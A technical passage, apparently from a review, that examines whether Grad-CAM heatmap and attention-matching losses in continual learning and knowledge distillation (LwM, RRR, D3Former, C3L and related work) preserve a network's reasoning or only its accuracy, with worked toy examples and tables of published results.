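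Zagoruyko and Komodakis also trained another small network to match its teacher's gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which is closer to a gradient heatmap. Its error rate fell from 13.5% to 12.1%. Two penalties that involved no teacher also helped. Keeping the gradients small reduced the error rate to 12.5%, and requiring a mirrored photograph to produce a mirrored gradient reduced it to 11.8%. These were single runs, but they suggest that a heatmap penalty can raise accuracy without passing on anything about what a teacher relies on.

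### One step of Learning without Memorizing

Dhar and colleagues adapted the idea to incremental learning in a method called Learning without Memorizing (LwM). The teacher is an earlier version of the student, and the student has no images of the old classes. It has to keep recognizing flickers while training only on photographs of other things. Dhar and colleagues assume that the new images share some visual patterns with the old classes, and that the teacher's response to those patterns is the only information left about the old data.

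This is also why they didn't use Zagoruyko and Komodakis's maps, which show the network's activity in general. A photograph of a new class contains no old-class object for the network to respond to strongly, so a general map would mostly miss the photograph's faint resemblances to old classes. They needed a heatmap for one particular old class, which Grad-CAM provides.

Suppose a network recognises ten bird species, including the flicker, and has to learn ten more. A training step works like this:

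1. Keep a frozen copy of the current network as the teacher. The student starts with the same weights, plus new outputs for the ten new species.
2. Show both networks a photograph of a new species, such as a blue jay.
3. Compute L_C, which is low if the student labels the photograph "blue jay".
4. Compute the ordinary distillation loss, L_D = −Σᵢ yᵢ log ŷᵢ, where yᵢ and ŷᵢ are the teacher's and the student's outputs for old class i, each squashed to lie between 0 and 1.
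5. Find the old class that the student scores highest for this photograph, say the flicker.
6. Compute a Grad-CAM heatmap for "flicker" in each network, using the last convolutional layer.
7. Write each heatmap as a list of numbers, divide the list by its length, and add up the absolute differences. This is the attention distillation loss, L_AD.
8. Adjust the student's weights to reduce the total loss.

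The total is

L = L_C + βL_D + γL_AD

where β and γ set how strongly the student must hold on to the old outputs and the old heatmaps. Dhar and colleagues repeat this for ten passes through the new images. The student then becomes the teacher for the next batch of classes.

For the heatmap term, take a heatmap with only four cells. If the teacher's is (3, 4, 0, 0) and the student's is (4, 3, 0, 0), both have length √(9 + 16) = 5. Dividing by 5 gives (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) and (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0), so

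L_AD = |0.6 − 0.8| + |0.8 − 0.6| + 0 + 0 = 0.4

If the student's heatmap were (0, 0, 3, 4), which highlights an entirely different area, the loss would be 2.8. If it were (6, 8, 0, 0), the loss would be zero, because the pattern is the same and normalising removes the difference in brightness.

L_AD starts at zero because the student begins as a copy of the teacher, and it grows as the student learns the new labels. Reducing it takes extra computation. Grad-CAM's weights are already gradients, so the training program has to differentiate a second time to find how changing the network would alter the heatmap.

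Descriptions of step 5 differ on whether the top old class comes from the student or the teacher. Dhar and colleagues take it from the student. *Class-incremental learning* (Masana, Liu and colleagues, 2020), a survey that tested thirteen methods, describes LwM as taking it from the teacher. The two versions are identical at the start of training. If the student later rates the blue jay as more like a sparrow than like a flicker, the first version would switch to comparing sparrow heatmaps, while the second would stay with flicker heatmaps. In both versions, each photograph constrains the heatmap of only one old class at a time.

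### Does the "why" improve accuracy?

Dhar and colleagues hypothesize that the heatmap loss, L_AD, preserves the "why" of a prediction. To illustrate this, they show a photograph that a network kept labelling "dial telephone" after learning more classes, even though its heatmap had moved to the wrong region. The distillation loss was 0.09, the same as in a case where the heatmap had stayed in the right place, while the heatmap loss was higher. This example shows that the two losses measure different things, but it doesn't show that the heatmap loss measures the network's reasons.

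The main evidence for the hypothesis is accuracy. The baseline was LwF-MC, a version of Learning without Forgetting (LwF) that uses L_C and L_D but not L_AD. On 100 ImageNet classes, learned ten at a time, LwM led this baseline by more than 30 percentage points after 40 classes and by more than 50 points after all 100. These figures count an answer as correct if the right label is among the network's top five. LwM also beat iCaRL, even though iCaRL stores old images. It beat the baseline on CIFAR-100 too, whether the classes arrived in batches of 10, 20 or 50.

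Dhar and colleagues' other results are less informative about heatmaps. After learning 100 bird species, LwM reached 34.52% accuracy, compared with 17.40% for a network trained only on each new batch. But LwM also uses ordinary distillation, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preserving heatmaps. Accuracy collapsed when they used the heatmap loss without ordinary distillation, so the heatmap loss can't replace distillation.

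Masana and colleagues didn't find the same advantage when they ran the methods in a common framework. They trained a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks of ten classes, repeated this ten times, and averaged the results. The table shows average accuracy over all the tasks learned so far, in percent, for networks with no stored images and with 2,000:

| Method | No stored images, after 2 / 5 / 10 tasks | 2,000 stored images, after 2 / 5 / 10 tasks |
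|---|---|---|
| Simple training on each task | 38.2 / 18.6 / 10.1 | 65.7 / 51.7 / 37.9 |
| LwF (ordinary distillation) | 55.4 / 41.6 / 30.2 | 63.4 / 46.2 / 30.8 |
| LwM | 57.8 / 37.4 / 21.9 | 65.5 / 52.7 / 37.4 |

LwM was designed to work without stored images. In that setting, it was slightly ahead of ordinary distillation after two tasks and more than eight points behind after ten. Dhar and colleagues reported the opposite for the same dataset, also split into batches of ten classes. Several differences between the studies might explain the conflicting results. Masana and colleagues describe a different choice of old class, used a much smaller network and a different version of the baseline, and tuned each method's settings without using later tasks. The last difference matters in practice because someone training a network incrementally doesn't have the later tasks to tune on.

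With 2,000 stored images, LwM beat ordinary distillation by almost seven points after ten tasks, but so did training on the new and stored images together without distillation. Masana and colleagues conclude that LwM with stored images outperforms this simple baseline, but their figures support that after five tasks and not after two or ten. On a longer test with 1,000 ImageNet classes in 25 tasks, LwM and LwF both kept losing accuracy after the fourth task, while the baseline levelled off.

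So the independent results don't show that a heatmap loss has a general advantage over ordinary distillation, but they suggest that it is more useful when the network still has access to some old images. A photograph of a blue jay may give only a vague heatmap for "flicker", whereas a photograph of a flicker contains the features the network needs to retain.

### Storing heatmaps with the images

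Ebrahimi and colleagues built their method, Remembering for the Right Reasons (RRR), around stored images. It extends experience replay, in which a network keeps a small sample of old training images and mixes them in with the new ones. After each task, RRR picks images at random from that task's training data, computes a heatmap for each one, and stores the image, its label and the heatmap. During later tasks it recomputes the heatmaps for the stored images and penalises any change:

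L = L_task + average over stored images of ‖H(x) − Ĥ‖₁

Here L_task is the classification loss, H(x) is the network's current heatmap for image x, Ĥ is the stored one, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between corresponding cells of the two maps. If the stored heatmap is (3, 4, 0, 0) and the current one is (4, 3, 0, 0), the image contributes 2 to the average, before any rescaling of the maps.

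RRR also keeps its target fixed, always comparing an image's current heatmap with the one saved when the image entered the memory. LwM replaces its teacher after every batch of classes, so small changes can accumulate. The tenth network has to resemble only the ninth, which had to resemble only the eighth. Because RRR saves its target heatmaps, it doesn't need a second network to supply them during training.

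Grad-CAM heatmaps take up very little space. A heatmap from ResNet-18 has 49 cells, which take 196 bytes at four bytes per cell. The uncompressed photograph, 224 by 224 pixels with one byte for each of three colour values, takes 150,528 bytes. Heatmaps for 2,000 photographs need about as much room as three of the photographs. A gradient heatmap stored at one byte per pixel would need a third as much room as the photograph.

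Heatmaps can also help decide which pixels to store. In *Saliency-Augmented Memory Completion for Continual Learning*, Bai, Ling and colleagues (2022) kept only the pixels that Grad-CAM marked as important and trained a second network to fill in the rest. However, this doesn't constrain the classifier's heatmaps.

Ebrahimi and colleagues added their penalty to several existing methods and reported average improvements of 2 to 4 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and 3 to 6 on 100 ImageNet classes. The table shows accuracy over all 100 classes after the last of ten tasks. EEIL finishes each task with a round of training on equal numbers of old and new images, BiC corrects the bias towards new classes, and iTAML trains the network to adapt quickly to any task:

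| Base method | CIFAR-100, alone | CIFAR-100, with RRR | ImageNet-100, alone | ImageNet-100, with RRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience replay | 38.1 | 39.1 | 50.1 | 55.1 |
| EEIL | 48.7 | 51.7 | 75.4 | 77.0 |
| BiC | 50.3 | 52.1 | 81.1 | 84.1 |
| iTAML | 77.8 | 79.7 | 89.8 | 91.9 |
| LwF | 24.2 | 27.1 | 36.7 | 41.5 |

RRR helped in every case, though the gain for plain replay on CIFAR-100 was no larger than the variation between runs. The LwF comparison is harder to interpret. Ebrahimi and colleagues say that LwF used no replay, but RRR's loss requires old images to recompute their heatmaps, so some of the improvement over LwF alone could come from access to those images.

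They attribute the larger gains on ImageNet to larger, better photographs, which produce larger heatmaps. CIFAR-100 images are only 32 by 32 pixels, so the last layer has few positions to highlight. Zagoruyko and Komodakis had made a similar point about CIFAR images and their own maps.

When RRR is added to plain replay on CIFAR-100, the published accuracy gain is a whole number of percentage points in all 28 comparisons, even though the tables give accuracy to one decimal place. The comparisons cover each task in one sequence of ten and another of twenty, except the first task of each, where RRR has no effect yet. Averages over three runs would not normally produce only whole-number gains, so the exact size of these gains needs an independent check.

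Ebrahimi and colleagues also tested RRR with very few examples of each new class. The network first learned 100 bird species from 3,000 photographs, then another 100 species over ten tasks, from five photographs per species. Final accuracy rose from 19.8% with plain replay to 23.6% when they added Grad-CAM heatmaps. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad heatmaps each gave 21.5%, although SmoothGrad averaged 40 gradients for every heatmap. The penalty therefore also helps with other kinds of heatmap, but Grad-CAM heatmaps worked best, and they were the coarsest and needed the fewest resources.

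Adding RRR to TOPIC, a method designed for this few-example setting, raised final accuracy from 26.2% to 29.2%. A network trained on all the classes together finished well ahead, at 35.6%. Ebrahimi and colleagues describe the two as nearly on par, which was true midway through the sequence (42.3% against 42.8% after seven tasks) but not at the end. They also report that heatmap peaks landed on the bird more often with RRR.

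These comparisons all test a network with the heatmap penalty against one without it. Zagoruyko and Komodakis improved accuracy with gradient penalties that had no teacher, so RRR's penalty might help whatever heatmaps it stores. A better control would store the wrong heatmaps, for example by swapping them between images. If that helped just as much, the benefit could not come from remembering what mattered in each photograph.

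### A transformer with three constraints

*D3Former* combines a heatmap loss with two other protections against forgetting. One keeps the network's internal features for old images pointing in the same direction as before. The other adjusts the class scores to make up for having far fewer images of old classes than of new ones. The heatmap loss sums the absolute differences between the Grad-CAM heatmaps of the current network and the previous one. *D3Former* uses the previous network as the teacher, as LwM does, but compares heatmaps only on stored images of old classes, as RRR does.

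The paper reports that training was more stable when distillation was restricted to stored images. Average accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 72.21%, compared with 71.87% when distillation also covered the new images. The gap was wider for a version of the network that divided images into larger patches (67.07% against 65.45%). The paper's explanation is that new images can draw the network towards distracting regions, and that too many constraints make it harder to learn the new classes.

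*D3Former* also measured how much each part contributed, in a test that began with 50 CIFAR-100 classes and added ten at a time. Removing the heatmap loss lowered average accuracy substantially, from 72.21% to 67.85%. Removing other parts lowered it further, to 57.34% without feature distillation and 60.26% without the adjustment for rare classes. The heatmap loss did not improve accuracy when used by itself.

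The benefit nearly disappeared in a convolutional network. With a ResNet-18 on 100 ImageNet classes, adding the heatmap loss to the first two parts raised accuracy from 71.84% to 71.97%. Forgetting, measured as the drop in accuracy on the first task's classes, fell from 24.25 to 23.18 points. The type of network may not be the reason, since the dataset and the weight of the heatmap loss also differed between the two experiments, and Ebrahimi and colleagues had reported gains of several points with the same kind of network on 100 ImageNet classes. The gain from a heatmap loss seems to depend heavily on which other protections against forgetting are already in place.

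### Heatmap losses in 2025 and 2026

Many recent methods preserve the network's internal features directly. *S2IL* (2025) describes matching feature maps as a key approach to incremental learning, and proposes preserving their spatial structure without forcing every value to stay the same. It uses Grad-CAM only to measure how far each network's feature importances deviate from those of a reference network.

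Elisha and colleagues provide the most recent large comparison that includes RRR. They tested it in October 2026 against their own method, C3L, and more than a dozen others. All the replay methods could store 1,000 images. These are some of the accuracies after the last task, for 200 bird species and two collections of photographs chosen to be difficult for standard classifiers:

| Network | Method | Birds (CUB) | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
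|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Experience replay | 64.34 | 55.01 | 57.84 |
| ResNet-18 | DER++ | 71.45 | 61.43 | 64.44 |
| ResNet-18 | RRR | 72.21 | 61.73 | 64.82 |
| ResNet-18 | C3L | 79.73 | 67.84 | 71.12 |
| Vision transformer | RRR | 76.94 | 60.52 | 70.19 |
| Vision transformer | PLAN with replay | 79.24 | 65.48 | 72.85 |
| Vision transformer | MOS with replay | 78.82 | 67.84 | 73.62 |
| Vision transformer | C3L | 83.65 | 71.14 | 76.83 |

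On ResNet-18, RRR beat plain replay by about seven or eight points. This gain is larger than the one Ebrahimi and colleagues found, and it is an independent sign that the method works. However, DER++, which stores the network's old class scores with each image instead of its heatmaps, did almost as well. Across all five datasets in the study, RRR's lead over the best ordinary replay method was between 0.2 and 0.4 points, less than the typical variation between runs.

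On the vision transformer, PLAN and MOS with replay both beat RRR on every dataset. These two methods keep most of a pretrained network fixed and train small added modules. The gap was widest on ImageNet-A, where MOS led by more than seven points. Elisha and colleagues had to adapt RRR to the transformer themselves, so a better adaptation might narrow the gap. For instance, replacing Grad-CAM with AttnLRP raised RRR's accuracy on the bird dataset from 76.94% to 78.09%, which was still below MOS and PLAN.

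RRR on the transformer also needed more stored images. On a collection of paintings, cartoons and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, cutting the memory from 1,000 images to 200 lowered its accuracy from 78.83% to 71.48%. PLAN with replay dropped only from 80.13% to 77.78%. The heatmaps take up almost no storage, but their usefulness depends on storing enough images with them.

Other researchers constrain the attention weights a transformer computes with, rather than a Grad-CAM heatmap. *Attention Retention for Continual Learning with Vision Transformers* (2026) reports 81.17% accuracy on the same collection of renditions with its full method and 49.43% without the attention masks.

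C3L, the strongest method in Elisha and colleagues' comparison, still uses a heatmap loss, but its main target is a set of image regions that show each class's distinctive features. A language model lists visible parts and features of each class, such as a curved beak, and a segmentation model finds them in the stored images. The loss trains the network to place its relevance, computed with LRP or AttnLRP, inside those regions. Elisha and colleagues chose this target over the network's own earlier heatmap because they argue that heatmap may already be wrong. A second term preserves the pattern of the old heatmap in the rest of the image. Removing this term from the transformer version lowered accuracy on the birds from 83.65% to 78.42%, and removing the target regions instead lowered it to 73.74%.

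## Does an unchanged heatmap mean unchanged reasoning?

A heatmap is a summary, so networks that work differently can have the same one. LwM and RRR both penalise a network when its heatmaps change, in the hope of preserving its reasons as well as its answers. Both have sometimes improved accuracy, but the penalty doesn't prevent changes that leave the heatmaps the same, and these may include changes to the reasoning.

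### Five networks with the same heatmap

Imagine a flicker classifier whose last convolutional layer has only two positions, one over the bird's head and one over some water behind it. The layer has three feature maps. One responds to the red stripe on the head, with activations (3, 0). Another responds to the head's shape, also with (3, 0). The last responds to water, with (0, 1). The flicker score is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, the bias. The stripe has a weight of 1, the shape 0, and water −1 because flickers are land birds. The bias is 0:

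flicker score = 1 × 3 + 0 × 3 − 1 × 1 + 0 = 2

Grad-CAM adds the weighted maps to get (3, −1), and its ReLU turns this into (3, 0). A newly learned class, the blue jay, scores 1 for this photograph, so the network answers "flicker". Now change one thing at a time:

| Change | Flicker score | Grad-CAM heatmap | Heatmap divided by its length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | (3, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Lower the bias by 3 | −1 | (3, 0) | (1, 0) |
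| Change the weight of water from −1 to −4 | −1 | (3, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Cut every weight to a tenth | 0.2 | (0.3, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Swap the weights of stripe and shape | 2 | (3, 0) | (1, 0) |

Grad-CAM uses only activations and gradients, and the bias affects neither. Lowering the bias by 3 takes the flicker score from 2 to −1, below the blue jay's 1, so the network now answers "blue jay". The heatmap stays the same, however, so the heatmap loss is zero. Ordinary distillation would penalize this change because it compares the scores after squashing them to between 0 and 1. The flicker's squashed score falls from 0.88 to 0.27, which raises its term in the loss from 0.11 to 1.16.

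Increasing the weight of the evidence against "flicker" also flips the answer, but the heatmap stays the same because the ReLU sets negative values to zero. Shrinking all the weights flips the answer too, but LwM misses the change because it divides each heatmap by its length. RRR's formula doesn't include this division, so it would penalise the dimmer heatmap unless the maps are rescaled first.

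Lowering the bias seems to change only how much evidence the network needs to classify an image as a flicker, not its reasons for doing so. The bias example therefore shows only that a preserved heatmap needn't preserve the answer. Swapping stripe and shape does change the reasoning, because the network now uses shape instead of colour, yet the answer and the heatmap stay the same. For a flicker with no red stripe, the original network would give a score of −1 and the altered one a score of 2.

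A real network can change in far more ways without altering its heatmap. The last layer of a ResNet-18 has 25,088 activations (512 maps of 49 cells), which Grad-CAM reduces to 49 numbers. For a single photograph, the heatmap fixes only a sum over the 512 maps, not the contribution of any one of them. Keeping the heatmap the same therefore doesn't ensure that the network goes on responding to each visual feature in the same way, although Dhar and colleagues argue that it does, by restricting how the gradients of the class score can change.

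The loss becomes stricter with more photographs. A photograph of a flicker without a stripe would expose the swap, because the two networks would produce different heatmaps for it. If the feature maps never changed, the heatmaps of a dozen or so varied photographs could in principle determine all 512 weights for a class, up to a common factor. So a heatmap loss over many images does constrain what the last layer uses. But no number of photographs would reveal the bias, and training also changes the earlier layers, which have millions of weights. LwM is further limited because it compares heatmaps for only one old class per photograph, and none of its photographs show an old class.

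The loss therefore constrains which parts of the image supply the network's net evidence for a class. Many models can share the same attribution. The impossibility theorem for complete and linear methods also rests on this fact, although the theorem doesn't cover Grad-CAM. Taimeskhanov and colleagues cite work in which researchers deliberately altered networks to make their Grad-CAM heatmaps misleading, with little or no loss of accuracy.

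### The heatmap loss without ordinary distillation

Dhar and colleagues ran one experiment that bears on this directly. They trained a network on ImageNet classes, ten at a time, with the classification loss and the heatmap loss but no ordinary distillation. The table compares its accuracy with that of the full method, counting an answer as correct if the right label is among the top five:

| Training losses | 20 classes | 30 classes | 40 classes | 50 classes | 60 classes |
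|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without ordinary distillation | 84.95% | 55.82% | 43.46% | 36.36% | 26.78% |
| Full LwM | 99.55% | 99.18% | 98.72% | 98.10% | 97.22% |

A network that recognised the ten newest classes perfectly and never put an older one in its top five would score about 17% after 60 classes. This network scored 26.78%, so it had kept very little of what it had learned before.

Dhar and colleagues say they didn't design the heatmap loss to be used alone, so this isn't a failure of their method. The bias example suggests why it might happen. The photographs all show new classes, so the network can reduce its classification loss by lowering the scores of every old class. The heatmap loss doesn't stop it from doing this through the biases.

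Nobody tested that explanation in this experiment, though. One test would be to readjust the biases and see whether the accuracy came back. Another would be to compute the network's heatmaps for photographs of old classes, which the paper shows for other versions of the method but not for this one. Those heatmaps may have changed too, since the loss acts only on photographs of new classes. If they did, the loss failed to preserve the heatmaps, and we can't conclude from the collapse that preserving them is not enough.

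The ordinary distillation loss also misses some changes. In the "dial telephone" example, only the heatmap loss responded when the heatmap moved to the wrong region (0.82, compared with 0.15 when it stayed in place), so it makes sense to combine the two losses.

### Do the heatmaps stay where they were?

Ebrahimi and colleagues used the pointing game to check whether RRR keeps a network's heatmaps in the right place. They took the networks that had learned 200 bird species over eleven tasks and counted how often the brightest point of the heatmap fell on the bird. They also calculated how much this share had changed since the network learned each task. The last two columns cover correct answers only, and give the share of them in which the peak was on the bird:

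| Method | Peak on bird, end of training | Change since learning each task (points) | Correct answers with peak on bird, just after learning | Same, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience replay | 54.0% | −17.4 | 80.0% | 68.9% |
| Replay with RRR | 58.5% | −15.6 | 82.1% | 70.3% |
| TOPIC | 72.7% | −0.9 | 91.0% | 88.4% |
| TOPIC with RRR | 74.2% | −2.1 | 92.8% | 89.1% |

At the end of training, localisation was better with RRR than without it for both methods. RRR's effect on drift is less clear. With RRR, the decline over time shrank from 17.4 points to 15.6 for plain replay but grew from 0.9 to 2.1 for TOPIC. Among correct answers, the share with the peak on the bird fell slightly more with RRR for both methods (11.8 points compared with 11.1 for replay, and 3.7 compared with 2.6 for TOPIC).

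We can calculate from these figures how good the heatmaps were just after the network learned each task. At that point, the average share for replay was 72.7% with RRR and 69.8% without it, and for TOPIC it was 76.1% with RRR and 73.5% without it. So 2.9 points of replay's final 4.5-point gain were already present when the network first learned the classes. TOPIC's gain shrank from 2.6 points at first to 1.5 at the end.

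This is odd if RRR works by remembering, because it has no stored heatmap for a new species while the network is learning it. Perhaps penalising heatmap changes on the older birds makes the network rely more on birds in general. That would be useful, but it's a different benefit from remembering.

Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that their method makes better predictions because it finds the right evidence. The pointing game can't establish this. A peak on the bird is plausible but may not be faithful, and the peak would stay on the bird if the network switched from using the stripe to using the shape of the head. Measuring how closely the final heatmaps match the stored ones would be a more direct test of memory. The paper also gives margins of error for its accuracy figures but not for its pointing-game results, so a difference of one or two points in those results may mean little.

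The paper's accuracy figures are also inconsistent. It reports that when the peak was on the bird, TOPIC's answer was correct 97.4% of the time at the end of training. The peak was on the bird in 72.7% of photographs, so TOPIC must have been right at least 70% of the time on average, but its reported final accuracy over all 200 species was 26.2%. The pointing-game tests may have been easier, for example by letting the network choose only among the species from one task.

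The paper also tracks the heatmap and answer for one photograph during training. With plain replay, the heatmap drifts and the answer becomes wrong. With RRR, the heatmap moves after the fifth task and the answer is wrong, but both later recover. The heatmap and answer change together here, but this is only one photograph, and a change in the network's features could have caused both changes.

### Students that inherit a teacher's reasons

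Better evidence for heatmap matching comes from outside incremental learning, where the teacher is a separate network that has finished training. Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Good Teachers Explain*, add a heatmap term to ordinary distillation:

L = L_KD + λ(1 − cos(E_T, E_S))

L_KD compares the two networks' output probabilities. E_T and E_S are the teacher's and student's heatmaps for the class the teacher predicts, and λ weights the heatmap term. The cosine is 1 when two heatmaps have the same pattern, whatever their brightness. For ordinary networks, the heatmaps come from Grad-CAM.

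They tested the method on a version of Waterbirds in which every training photograph of a water bird has a water background and every land bird a land background. The label alone gives a student no reason to prefer the bird to the scenery. The teacher, a ResNet-50, had earlier training with human annotations that guided it to use the bird. The test photographs had swapped backgrounds, so a student relying entirely on the scenery would get almost every one wrong. These are the results for four types of student:

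| Student | Accuracy, ordinary distillation | Accuracy, with heatmaps | Agreement with teacher, ordinary distillation | Agreement with teacher, with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 20.5% | 32.2% | 55.5% | 64.4% |
| EfficientNet | 27.5% | 37.8% | 59.0% | 68.7% |
| MobileNet | 22.3% | 36.0% | 57.0% | 68.2% |
| ShuffleNet | 23.1% | 37.0% | 57.1% | 68.6% |

This tests behaviour, so it doesn't depend on trusting the heatmaps. Students that matched the teacher's heatmaps relied less on the background and gave the teacher's answer more often. Because there are only two classes, accuracy and agreement together show where the improvement came from. About 10 of ConvNeXt's 12 extra points came from photographs that the teacher also classified correctly.

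The transfer was far from complete. All four students still scored below the 50% expected from guessing, so they followed the background more often than the bird. The teacher scored only 61.2% on these photographs, against 99.0% on photographs with the usual backgrounds.

Waterbirds also suits heatmaps unusually well, because the good feature and the bad one are in different places and a 7 by 7 grid can record location. The experiment doesn't show whether a student would inherit a preference for shape over colour when both are on the bird's head.

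Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also distilled a ResNet-34 into a ResNet-18 on ImageNet. With 50 photographs per class, adding heatmaps raised the student's accuracy from 49.8% to 54.9% and its agreement with the teacher from 55.5% to 61.7%. With 200 per class, they raised accuracy by one point. With the full dataset, accuracy stayed at 71.8% and agreement rose by only 0.4 points. Heatmaps seem to help most when the student has few examples of the teacher's outputs. That is encouraging for incremental learning, where old photographs are scarce or missing.

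Their comparison with an older method roughly shows how much each part contributes. With 50 photographs per class, a student trained on labels alone reached 23.3%. Matching the teacher's heatmaps as well raised this to 35.0%, matching its output probabilities instead raised it to 49.8%, and matching both raised it to 54.9%. The training recipes differ in other details, but the pattern resembles the LwM result, with heatmaps carrying some information about the teacher and outputs carrying more.

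Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also tested stored heatmaps, which RRR uses too. They computed each teacher heatmap once, then cropped and shifted it along with the photograph during training. Training on these stored heatmaps still helped, although less than computing a fresh heatmap every time. The student was a B-cos transformer, from a family of networks designed to supply their own heatmaps. When the researchers shifted a photograph by a few pixels, the student's heatmap moved almost exactly with it, whereas the teacher's heatmaps still varied with the size of the shift. The student had copied a property of the stored heatmaps that the teacher's computation didn't have. A network can evidently learn to produce a target heatmap without learning the process that generated it.

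### Would the wrong heatmaps work as well?

Chowdhury, Liang and colleagues also found that explanations improve distillation. In *Improving Knowledge Distillation with Teacher's Explanation* (2023), students given explanations of groups of features substantially outperformed ordinary distilled students of similar size. But the benefit may come simply from adding a penalty, as it did when Zagoruyko and Komodakis used gradient penalties without a teacher.

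Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan tested this possibility in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (2020). In visual question answering (VQA), a model answers questions about photographs, but models often give the most common answer to that type of question without using the picture. Models that do this score poorly on the VQA-CPv2 benchmark because different answers are common in its test set. Two methods, HINT and SCR, were designed to correct the problem by training the model's gradients to be largest in the regions that people consider relevant.

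Shrestha and colleagues retrained both methods with the wrong regions:

| Regions used in training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant to people | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, chosen once | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, changed on every pass through the data | 48.1% | 49.2% |

Without either method, the model scored 40.1%, so the gain of eight or nine points was real, but it didn't depend on the regions. The versions also got largely the same questions right and wrong, with about 90% overlap between those trained on relevant regions and those trained on wrong ones. Accuracy on the training set fell from 84.0% to between about 70% and 76% in every version. Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the penalty works by disrupting the model's memory of common answers. They got 48.9% without using any regions, by adding a penalty that pushed every answer's score towards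 zero on 1% of the training data.

The relevant regions had some effect on the model's gradients. Even so, the region with the largest gradient was outside the three most relevant ones for 70% of HINT's correct answers and 80% of SCR's.

This result doesn't apply directly to RRR, because forgetting the training data helps on VQA-CPv2, while an incremental learner has to remember it. On a version of the benchmark without the change in answers, HINT and SCR reduced accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%. But neither RRR's published experiments nor the Waterbirds experiments include a control with heatmaps swapped between photographs, although the Waterbirds students' higher agreement with the teacher is harder to attribute to a general disruption. Discouragingly, Elisha and colleagues found that RRR gave almost no improvement on unusual photographs unlike those used in training.

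### What ordinary distillation already transfers

A heatmap loss has less to add if training a student to match the teacher's outputs already passes on much of the teacher's reasoning. In *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022) compared distilled students with students of the same design trained without a teacher, checking whose Grad-CAM heatmaps were closer to the teacher's on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. The distilled student's heatmap was closer clearly more than half the time, even though its training had involved only output probabilities.

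Distillation also transferred a property that a heatmap would hardly show. Ojha and colleagues trained a teacher on photographs with randomly altered colours, so that it learned to rely less on colour. They then distilled it into a student using only normal photographs, and tested how often each network gave the same answer before and after a change of colour:

| Network | Same answer after a colour change |
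|---|---|
| Teacher trained with altered colours | 92.5% |
| Student without a teacher | 71.3% |
| Student of that teacher | 82.1% |
| Student of an ordinary teacher | 74.0% |

A bird's colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so a Grad-CAM heatmap could look the same whether the network used colour or shape. Even so, the output probabilities contained enough information to pass on about half of the teacher's advantage.

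The students inherited weaknesses too. Images altered to fool one teacher, a VGG-19, also fooled a smaller network distilled from it 69.7% of the time, and one trained without it 62.3% of the time. When the researchers altered images to fool an unrelated network instead, the rates were almost equal, at 70.5% and 69.0%. So the distilled student had picked up something specific to its teacher, and hadn't simply become easier to fool.

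Ojha and colleagues explain this with a linear classifier that has m inputs. If the student must reproduce the teacher's exact scores, each example gives one equation, and m + 1 sufficiently varied examples determine every weight and the bias. The student must then use the teacher's decision rule. Matching heatmaps can't ensure this even for a linear classifier, because it leaves the bias free. In deep networks, matching scores doesn't guarantee the same rule either, since a student may match the teacher's outputs on the training photographs and still compute them differently.

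Distillation can teach a student things its training images don't show. In one experiment, the teacher had learned handwritten digits on plain, coloured and photographic backgrounds, while the student trained only on plain ones. Distillation raised the student's accuracy on coloured backgrounds from 72.9% to 91.8%. LwM relies on a similar effect, since it is meant to preserve old classes using photographs of new ones. But recognising the same ten digits on a new background is probably easier than retaining a class that never appears in the training images.

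Transfer was often partial and sometimes reduced the student's accuracy. A teacher that strongly preferred shape to texture raised its student's shape preference from 0.21 to 0.50, compared with the teacher's 0.81, but the student's ImageNet accuracy fell from 70.0% to 61.5%. With a weaker distillation loss, the student kept its accuracy, but its shape preference reached only 0.26. When the teacher was a transformer and the student a convolutional network, the preference didn't change. An incremental learner has an advantage because its teacher is an earlier copy of itself with the same design.

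Researchers can also constrain a network's internal representations directly, which restricts changes in its reasoning more than matching heatmaps or outputs does. But learning anything new requires some internal change. *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026) found that holding the first task's representation in place during replay reduced drift but made the network worse at learning new tasks.

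## Does preserving a transformer's attention weights constrain it more?

Preserving a transformer's attention weights constrains the network more than preserving a Grad-CAM heatmap, because the weights are part of the network's computation. They determine how much each position draws from every other position, but not what information it draws.

Suppose an attention layer combines two patches of a photograph, the flicker's head and some water, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. For simplicity, suppose each patch's value is a single number, 1 for the head and 0 for the water. The output is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. If later training changes the head's value to −1, the output becomes 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 0 = −0.9. The weights haven't changed, so a picture of them would still highlight the head. But if the next layer treats positive numbers as evidence for "flicker", the head now counts against "flicker".

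Values also matter in real networks. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, multiplied each attention weight in BERT by the length of the vector it applies to. BERT puts large weights on the markers that separate passages of text, but the vectors there are short, so the markers contribute little. BERT also plays down common words by giving them shorter vectors. A word's rarity had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the length of its vector, but only 0.06 with its attention weight. A penalty that kept BERT's attention weights the same would therefore still let it change how much common words count.

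### How much of a network is in its attention?

*On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2024) tested how much of a pretrained network's advantage comes from its attention weights alone. The teacher was a large vision transformer that had learned to fill in missing parts of photographs. The student had the same design but started with random parameters.

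They tried two methods. In attention copy, the student uses the teacher's attention weights for every image and learns everything else for itself. In attention distillation, the student computes its own weights, and a penalty pulls them towards the teacher's during training. The table compares the accuracy of both with training from scratch and with fine-tuning the whole teacher. The iNaturalist datasets contain photographs of plants and animals:

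| Dataset | From scratch | Attention copy | Attention distillation | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 83.0% | 85.1% | 85.7% | 85.7% |
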